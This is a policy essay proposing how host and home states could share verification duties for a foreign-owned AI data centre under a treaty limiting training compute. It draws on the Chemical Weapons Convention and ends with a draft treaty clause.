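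Power use is easy to measure, and the host's electricity company may already have the figures, but a busy data centre can draw similar amounts for permitted and forbidden work. Network traffic is more informative. With the methods of 2025, chips that are training a model have to exchange far more data than chips that are running a finished one, so inspectors could hinder training by allowing only slow connections between chips. Scher and colleagues still think that measurements from outside would give only clues, and that inspectors would also need cameras, access to the site or controls on the chips.

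Workload records and reruns depend much more on the home state. The operator would declare the jobs its chips had run, and inspectors would rerun some of them and compare the results. This should catch an operator that described a training run as something harmless. It would not catch a job that the operator left out, so inspectors would also need the chip count and power readings to check whether the declared jobs accounted for all the computing.

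To repeat a job, inspectors need the original code, data and model. These are among a company's most valuable secrets, and if they belong to a customer from a third country, Malaysia and the United States might both be unable to order their release.

Controls built into the chips could reduce the need for such disclosures by recording or limiting what the hardware does, but they are not ready. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that developing versions able to withstand a capable state trying to cheat in secret would take two to five years. They think refitting existing chips could take another one to two years.

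Training can also take place at several sites at once. Harack and colleagues make several deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that companies will be able to train a large model across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. Malaysia might then host a third of a training run, with the rest in Norway and Chile. Each host would see only its own part, and possibly only the operator or the customer would see the total. If this assumption is right, the home state's records will become more important.

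### Who has the duty in the main proposals

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) was an early proposal to assign duties by territory. Each state would ensure that advanced AI chips on its territory have certain features, including a unique identifier, and would report the chips' locations to an international organisation. This resembles the Convention's rule for chemical plants. It works well enough for counting chips, but not for checking their use.

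Harack and colleagues describe verification as a relationship between a Prover, the state that tries to show it is complying, and a Verifier, the state that examines the evidence. A state can have both roles at once, and the roles do not correspond neatly to host and home. Malaysia could prove how many chips were in the building, and the United States could prove what its company had declared, but a Verifier would need both accounts to judge the site.

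MIRI's draft mostly makes each member responsible for what happens "within its jurisdiction", but its list of definitions does not include jurisdiction. A member must report any training run above 10^22 FLOP by an entity within its jurisdiction. If an American company trains a model above that threshold in Malaysia, the duty to report could fall on Malaysia, where the run takes place, or on the United States, where the company is based. Both could have to report it, which would let inspectors compare the reports, but each government might also assume that the other had done so. The wording on chips more clearly makes the host responsible for ensuring that large clusters within its jurisdiction are in declared and monitored facilities.

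The draft is more exact about moving chips across a border. Members must give at least 14 days' notice, and the sending and receiving states must both arrange the route, custody and receipt with the agreement's technical body. This shared duty has a definite beginning and end, so it should be fairly easy to tell which state has failed to meet it.

American and Chinese inspectors would have to be physically present and approve each monitored training run in writing. At the site in Malaysia, the United States would therefore be approving the work of its own company, with China as the main check on favouritism. Malaysia would have to accept the inspectors but would have no vote on the run. It would not have to contribute to the agreement's regular budget, because the governing council's members would pay for it. At first, the only members would be the United States and China.

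The draft also penalises the company when information is missing. If inspectors do not get enough access to the training data, the technical body can refuse to allow the run. If the body cannot verify that chips are free of prohibited work, the operator must turn them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. An American company that withheld its records would lose the use of an expensive data centre, whereas the United States lost almost nothing while its bombs lay on San José. If the company refused to comply, Malaysia, as the host, would still have to cut the power.

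## The Convention's division applied to one foreign-owned data centre

Suppose a company based in state A owns and runs a 100-megawatt AI data centre in state B. It uses some of the chips itself and rents the rest to customers, including one in state C. A and B belong to an agreement that bans training runs of more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. The case and the limit are invented, but the figures for chips, power and cost come from manufacturers and researchers.

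Several proposals for AI already draw on the Chemical Weapons Convention. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recommends a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the Convention as an inspiration for restricting access to compute. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) includes a case study of the OPCW, and Scher and colleagues borrow its challenge inspections. No published proposal appears to use the Convention's rule on abandoned weapons, so specialists have not yet had a chance to criticise the application below.

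### How many chips the site holds

Assume that the chips are Nvidia's Rubin processors, which come in racks of 72. Nvidia rates a rack at 227 kilowatts at its highest power setting. The site also needs power for other equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14 per cent for networking and other computing equipment, and then 20 per cent for cooling and electrical losses if a large cloud company runs the site. The sum is:

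- 227 kW ÷ 72 chips = 3.15 kW per chip
- 3.15 kW × 1.14 × 1.2 = 4.31 kW per chip
- 100,000 kW ÷ 4.31 kW = about 23,200 chips

At a less efficient site, where Epoch AI would add 40 per cent for cooling and losses, 100 megawatts would support about 19,900 chips. A design in Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* fits 1,152 chips into 5 megawatts, which gives 23,040 chips, or 320 racks, for 100 megawatts. The rest of the case uses 23,040 chips.

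An electricity meter could not confirm the number of chips. Nvidia offers software that moves unused power from one group of racks to another, and Nvidia's figure for a 100-megawatt site designed around this software is 40,000 chips. They could not all run at the highest power setting, because the racks alone would then draw 126 megawatts. But the same power supply could serve anywhere from 20,000 to 40,000 chips, so someone has to go in and count them.

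Each chip can perform 17.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the 8-bit format that most leading developers use for training, according to Epoch AI. If its chips ran at half that speed, the site would reach the limit of 10^27 operations in 57 days. The site would cost $3 billion at the rate of about $30 billion per gigawatt in Epoch AI's cost model, and roughly $2 billion of that would be for computing equipment.

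### Naming the responsible state

Under the Convention, a state becomes an abandoning state by accepting the role, being identified by others or losing a dispute. An AI agreement should keep this rule's provision for an outside inspectorate to investigate who is responsible, since companies can hide their owners behind subsidiaries.

The timing has to change because a data centre can have a new owner, and a new home state, within a day, whereas the state that abandoned a shell stays the same. San José also showed that a government has more reason to deny its role once it knows what the role will cost. B should therefore register the company's home state before the site opens, and A should accept in writing. B can insist on this because it can refuse to license the site. If the company later sells the site, A should keep its duties until the new home state accepts them.

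If one company owns the chips and another runs them, the home state's duties should go to the operator's state, because the operator holds the accounts and logs. The operator might be a small local subsidiary, so its state should be that of its ultimate parent company. If governments still disagree, the inspectorate should name a home state within 14 days, and that state should carry out the duties during any appeal.

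### What two declarations would reveal

The Convention's two separate declarations would work well for a data centre too. A would report the chips in the company's records of purchases, transfers and repairs. B would report the chips in its customs records and those its inspectors count in the building. Both would list chips by serial number, not just data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two reasons for tracking chips. Over 80 per cent of data centre power goes to work other than AI, and some centres might house classified government networks, which could make physical inspections politically difficult.

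Suppose A's declaration lists 320 racks but B's inspectors find only 288.

| | Company records, declared by A | Count on site, declared by B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racks | 320 | 288 | 32 |
| Chips | 23,040 | 20,736 | 2,304 |
| Site power needed at full load | 99 MW | 89 MW | 10 MW |
| Time to reach 10^27 operations | 57 days | 64 days | 19 months |

Either declaration would look normal by itself. The electricity bill would not reveal the discrepancy, because AI data centres draw 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, and an average of 65 megawatts would be consistent with 320 racks or 288. Only comparing the two declarations would show that 2,304 chips, worth about $200 million, are missing.

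If someone had moved the chips to a secret site with 10 megawatts of power, the chips would need 19 months to exceed the limit, which would give inspectors time to look for them. Scher and colleagues propose a much lower limit of 10^24 operations, which the same chips would exceed in about 14 hours.

The gap would not prove cheating by the company, since some racks might be away for repair or a delivery might be late. Inspectors could use the serial numbers to identify which 32 racks to ask about. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* considers a rule that would narrow the possible answers by allowing powerful chips only in factories, data centres, storage or disposal sites, or in transit for a limited time. If the agreement followed Scher and colleagues' draft, the company also could not simply claim to have scrapped the racks, because the draft treats broken chips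 as working until the technical body certifies their destruction.

B's count could also be higher than A's, for example if a customer had installed its own machines. Inspectors would then ask B for the import papers.

Comparing the two governments' declarations can catch a false count only if they get their figures separately. China's and Japan's declared totals of abandoned weapons differed by just 12 at the end of 2024, probably because joint teams identify the shells before either government declares them. Joint identification is sensible when both sides want to destroy the shells, but a poor way to catch a false count. If B's officials copied the company's inventory, both declarations would list 320 racks and nobody would notice the gap. Each state should have to submit its figures before seeing the other's.

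The Convention's 180-day limit for declaring later discoveries is much too long here, because the site could complete three forbidden runs in that time. The company should have to report chips before it moves them, and a government that finds undeclared chips should report them within days.

### The initial inspection

The agreement's own inspectors would then check both declarations, as OPCW inspectors do for shells. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties. They found that states nearly always inspected each other under bilateral treaties, but nearly half of the arrangements in multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution. They argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. That would be useful at this site because A may want to protect its company and B may want to keep its investor.

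Data centre inspectors would look for different things from the Convention's inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking a data centre's design, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear plants, to make sure that it has no hidden room for undeclared chips. It also recommends cameras to show whether anyone has removed chips or tampered with monitoring equipment.

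The company would worry about its trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering. If someone had tampered with 32 of the 320 racks, a random check of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. If someone had tampered with a single rack, the chance would be only 9 per cent.

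Under a limit of 10^27 operations, missing a single rack would hardly matter, because that rack would need 50 years to reach the limit. It could reach a limit of 10^24 in 18 days. A lower limit therefore needs much more intrusive inspections, a drawback its supporters should take into account.

### An agreed plan with dates for both states

The Convention gives the two states 180 days to submit an agreed plan. The requirement for agreement is worth keeping because A and B know their own laws and officials better than the inspectors do. But either state can block a plan by refusing to sign, and a site that is already running could break the limit several times during the talks.

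For a new site, A and B should have to agree on the plan before it opens. Each month of delay would then cost the company money, so it would press both governments to finish. For an existing site, A and B could have 60 days to agree, after which a standard plan written by the inspectorate would apply until they agreed on another.

The plan needs dates for B as well as A, to avoid a repeat of Xinzhou, where Japan missed a deadline while it waited for Chinese land. It also needs firmer wording than the 2022 plan for the shells, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which uses "best efforts" five times.

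The plan should also be legally binding. Lawyers writing for Bloomberg Law give the same advice to governments that want to store their data abroad, and cite the treaty that covers Estonia's server room in Luxembourg.

### What A would supply and what B would do

The Convention requires the abandoning state to supply all the money, technology and experts. With a foreign-owned data centre, the company's home state should have to supply whatever only it can obtain, above all an order that makes the company disclose its logs, code and customers' identities. The case for making that state's taxpayers pay for everything is much weaker, because the company earns money from the site.

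Monitoring would be cheap compared with the site. Ten resident inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, less than 0.2 per cent of the $3 billion the site cost to build. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency earn $80,000 to $130,000, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that paid normal international salaries would therefore struggle to hire people who could understand a training run. The inspectorate should also avoid the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment, which the same researchers blame for a loss of expertise.

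The company could pay a yearly fee into the inspectorate's budget. A fee based on the site's power supply would be better than one based on the number of declared chips, because the company couldn't lower it by hiding chips. B should be able to charge for its help, but at published rates, so that it gains nothing from slow work.

"Appropriate cooperation" should become a list of tasks. B would issue visas in advance, admit inspectors at short notice, hand over customs and electricity records, and cut the power if the inspectorate ordered it. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. That is a reasonable standard for B to apply when deciding where to allow the site.

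B would also need protection from legal claims by the company. The law firm Quinn Emanuel advises investors on which government actions against AI data centres may trigger investment treaty protections. If B cut the power, the company might demand compensation under such a treaty, and a small state might hesitate to risk a claim over a $3 billion site. A and B should agree beforehand that an order from the inspectorate gives the company no claim against B.

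### If A is outside the agreement

When an abandoning state has not joined the Convention, the territorial state may ask the OPCW and other members for help. Such help would not work for the data centre, because other members could send B money and experts but could not make a company in A disclose its records.

B should use its power to refuse the site, and could let a company from a non-member state run a large data centre only if the logs, encryption keys and responsible engineers were in B, where its courts could reach them. A stricter draft by Scher and colleagues would let only members own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. This would give A a strong reason to join, but it would require B to turn away a valuable investment, so B might prefer to stay outside the agreement too. The softer rule seems better while membership is small.

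If A had joined the agreement and B had not, A should forbid its company to run a large data centre in B. The Convention requires only a declaration in a comparable case, which would be of little use for chips that inspectors could not visit.

### Deadlines measured in days

Japan has missed four deadlines, and each time the shells stayed where they were while the governments set a new one. A data centre needs a rule that stops a suspicious job while the governments argue. If A had 30 days to answer a question about a job, the company could finish more than half of a forbidden run before the answer was due, compared with less than 4 per cent if A had 48 hours.

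An analysis in War on the Rocks considers whether breaches of any AI agreement would be detected soon enough for detection to be useful. It assumes the parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what would follow. For this data centre, the plan could specify that late records or a refused visit lead to suspension without a vote.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want unusual patterns of computing to trigger inspections automatically. They argue that governments do not request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect. The concern is reasonable, since no government has ever requested one under the Convention. An automatic trigger would especially help B if A were much more powerful.

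If the computing equipment lasts five years, a false alarm that idles the data centre wastes more than $1 million of it each day. Inspectors should therefore suspend only the suspicious job at first, and ask B to cut the power only if the company refuses to stop it. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe hardware that could automatically shut down a large cluster when it passed a threshold, but they acknowledge that not all such mechanisms are ready to use. Until they are, the last resort is an official in B who can cut off the electricity.

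### Liability

The Convention has no liability rule that could be applied to the data centre. Because it has none, the victims in Qiqihar had to prove in Japanese courts that Japan could have prevented their injuries.

Under the AI agreement, the company should pay injured people without making them prove fault. It could do so through compulsory insurance or a common fund. State A should cover any shortfall, since it can recover money from its own company. State B should contribute if it kept inspectors out.

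In November 2026, a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson criticised right-wing groups in Japan for claiming that the limitation period for liability over the abandoned shells had expired, Xinhua reported. An AI model could also cause harm years after its training, so the limitation period for claims over that harm should start when the injured person learns of the harm and its cause.

Proving what caused the harm would be harder than for mustard gas, because several sites may have trained the same model and people may have copied or altered it since. The simplest solution is to cover harm from any model whose training broke the limit, and let the companies that ran the sites divide the cost afterwards. This would not cover people harmed by lawful models, who would still depend on ordinary courts.

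### Which differences matter most

The host state invited the company and earns taxes from it, whereas China never accepted the shells, so the moral argument for making the home state pay for everything does not apply. The host state's consent would even take the case outside the Convention's rule on abandoned weapons, which covers only weapons left without consent. The practical argument for dividing duties still holds, because the host state controls access to the data centre and the home state has authority over the head office. The host state's consent therefore justifies giving it more duties than China has, but the home state's help is still necessary.

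The chips are valuable and in constant use, so the company loses money whenever they stop and has a strong reason to cooperate with enforcement. But their value also gives the company a reason to hide things, and B a reason to help it. Sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, while the same cluster can train medical models or cyberweapons. Inspectors would therefore have to judge what the machines are doing, which is harder than establishing what is in a shell.

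Japan can order its own officials to do the work in China. State A would have to act through a private company, which could challenge an order in court, go bankrupt or move its headquarters. Before the site opens, A therefore needs to have a law in force that requires disclosure even while an appeal is pending. The rule that A keeps its duties until another state accepts them would also apply if the company moved its headquarters.

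The customer in C is a bigger problem, because neither A nor B may be able to order it to disclose its code. Inspectors might not even know it existed, since Epoch AI notes that AI companies' arrangements for renting a particular data centre are often secret. The company that owns the data centre should have to name its large customers to the inspectorate, though not to the public, and rent large blocks of chips only to customers who agree in advance to inspection. If a customer refused inspection, its job would not start. The rental contract would give inspectors access that no government in the original division of duties can order, so C would not need a role of its own.

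Monitoring would last as long as the site. Nuclear arms control provides a precedent. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked that no banned missiles left in trucks, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. A permanent presence at a working site is therefore possible, although those inspectors only had to watch a gate.

The inspection rules would also need frequent changes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the Convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work. Nvidia projects that Rubin chips can train one type of large model with a quarter as many chips as the previous generation. If the company replaced its chips, the site could become much more powerful without using more electricity, so the declarations should give computing power as well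 as the number of chips. Scher and colleagues' draft would let the head of the technical body change limits immediately in an emergency, for 30 days before needing the governing council's approval. This is a good way to keep the rules up to date without giving the staff permanent control over them.

### Split, host-only and home-only duties

The best argument for splitting the duties is that A and B can each obtain evidence the other cannot. In this example, two independent records exposed the missing racks, and a company would have to deceive both governments to hide them. A host without specialists could also rely on A for technical help.

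The strongest reply is that making two governments responsible can give each a veto. In the Japan–China programme, either side could hold up a job, and each could blame the other. Deadlines for each duty and automatic suspension would reduce this problem, because delay would stop the computing instead of prolonging the danger. But A and B could still argue over whose failure caused the suspension.

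Supporters of host-only duties can cite the Convention's rule for chemical plants, which has led to thousands of inspections with little public conflict over ownership. B could get most of the missing evidence by requiring the company to keep its logs and keys on site. Companies could change owners without affecting the inspections, and local and foreign owners would face the same rules.

But logs in B would come from software the head office controls, so B might be unable to tell whether they were complete. B would also see only its own part of a training run spread over several countries. If the company ran a single isolated site, host-only duties with local records would probably be enough. A's help becomes much more valuable when the company can move work or chips between countries.

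One advantage of home-only duties is that A can see the company's operations everywhere, including the total size of a run divided among sites. Another is that few governments would need expert agencies, because a few countries are home to most large operators. Richardson and colleagues compared American and Chinese operators and found only American investment in 26 countries, only Chinese investment in 8, and both in 5.

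The strongest objection to a home-only rule is that the United States would be supervising its own companies in 26 other countries, and rivals would have little reason to trust the results. Its inspectors would still need the host state's permission to enter. The rule might work between close allies, but it seems the weakest of the three models for an agreement among rivals.

The best arrangement for the hypothetical data centre gives the host state, B, the main duty for the building and the chips, and gives the home state, A, a narrower duty to produce records and control the company. This is closer to the Convention's rule for chemical plants than to its rule for abandoned shells, but it adds duties for the home state where the host cannot do the job alone.

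### A draft clause

The clause below applies to any site above a size set by the agreement. The time limits are suggestions, and those for access, records and suspension are short compared with a 57-day run.

1. **Home state.** Before a site opens, the host state shall register the company that operates it and the state where that company's ultimate parent is based. That state shall accept the role of home state in writing. For an existing site, both shall do this within 30 days. If they disagree, the inspectorate shall name a home state within 14 days, which shall perform the duties during any appeal. A home state keeps its role until a successor accepts it.
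2. **Declarations.** Every 90 days, the home state shall declare the site's chips from company records, and the host state shall declare them from customs records and its own count. Neither shall see the other's declaration before submitting its own. The company shall report any transfer 14 days in advance. A state that discovers undeclared chips shall report them within 7 days.
3. **Plan.** The two states shall agree a plan that gives dated tasks to each. A new site may not open without one. If an existing site has no agreed plan after 60 days, the inspectorate's standard plan applies.
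4. **Access and records.** The host state shall admit inspectors within 12 hours of their arrival in the country. The home state shall ensure that the company gives them the logs, code and customer names they request within 48 hours. The company shall rent large blocks of chips only to customers who have accepted these terms.
5. **Suspension.** If access or records are late, or the two declarations differ and nobody explains the difference within 7 days, the company shall suspend the computing that the inspectorate specifies. If it does not, the host state shall cut the power within 24 hours. One state's failure does not excuse the other's, and the inspectorate shall publish which state caused the delay. The company has no claim against the host state for obeying the inspectorate.
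6. **Costs.** The company shall pay the inspectorate a yearly fee based on the site's power supply. The host state may charge for its help only at published rates.
7. **Non-members.** A host state shall not allow a company from a non-member state to operate a site unless all the records and keys that inspectors need are on its territory. A home state shall not allow its companies to operate a site in a non-member state.
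8. **Injury.** The company shall compensate anyone harmed by a model whose training broke the limit, without proof of fault. The home state shall pay what the company cannot, and may recover a share from a host state that obstructed inspection. The time limit for claims starts when the injured person learns of the harm and its cause.
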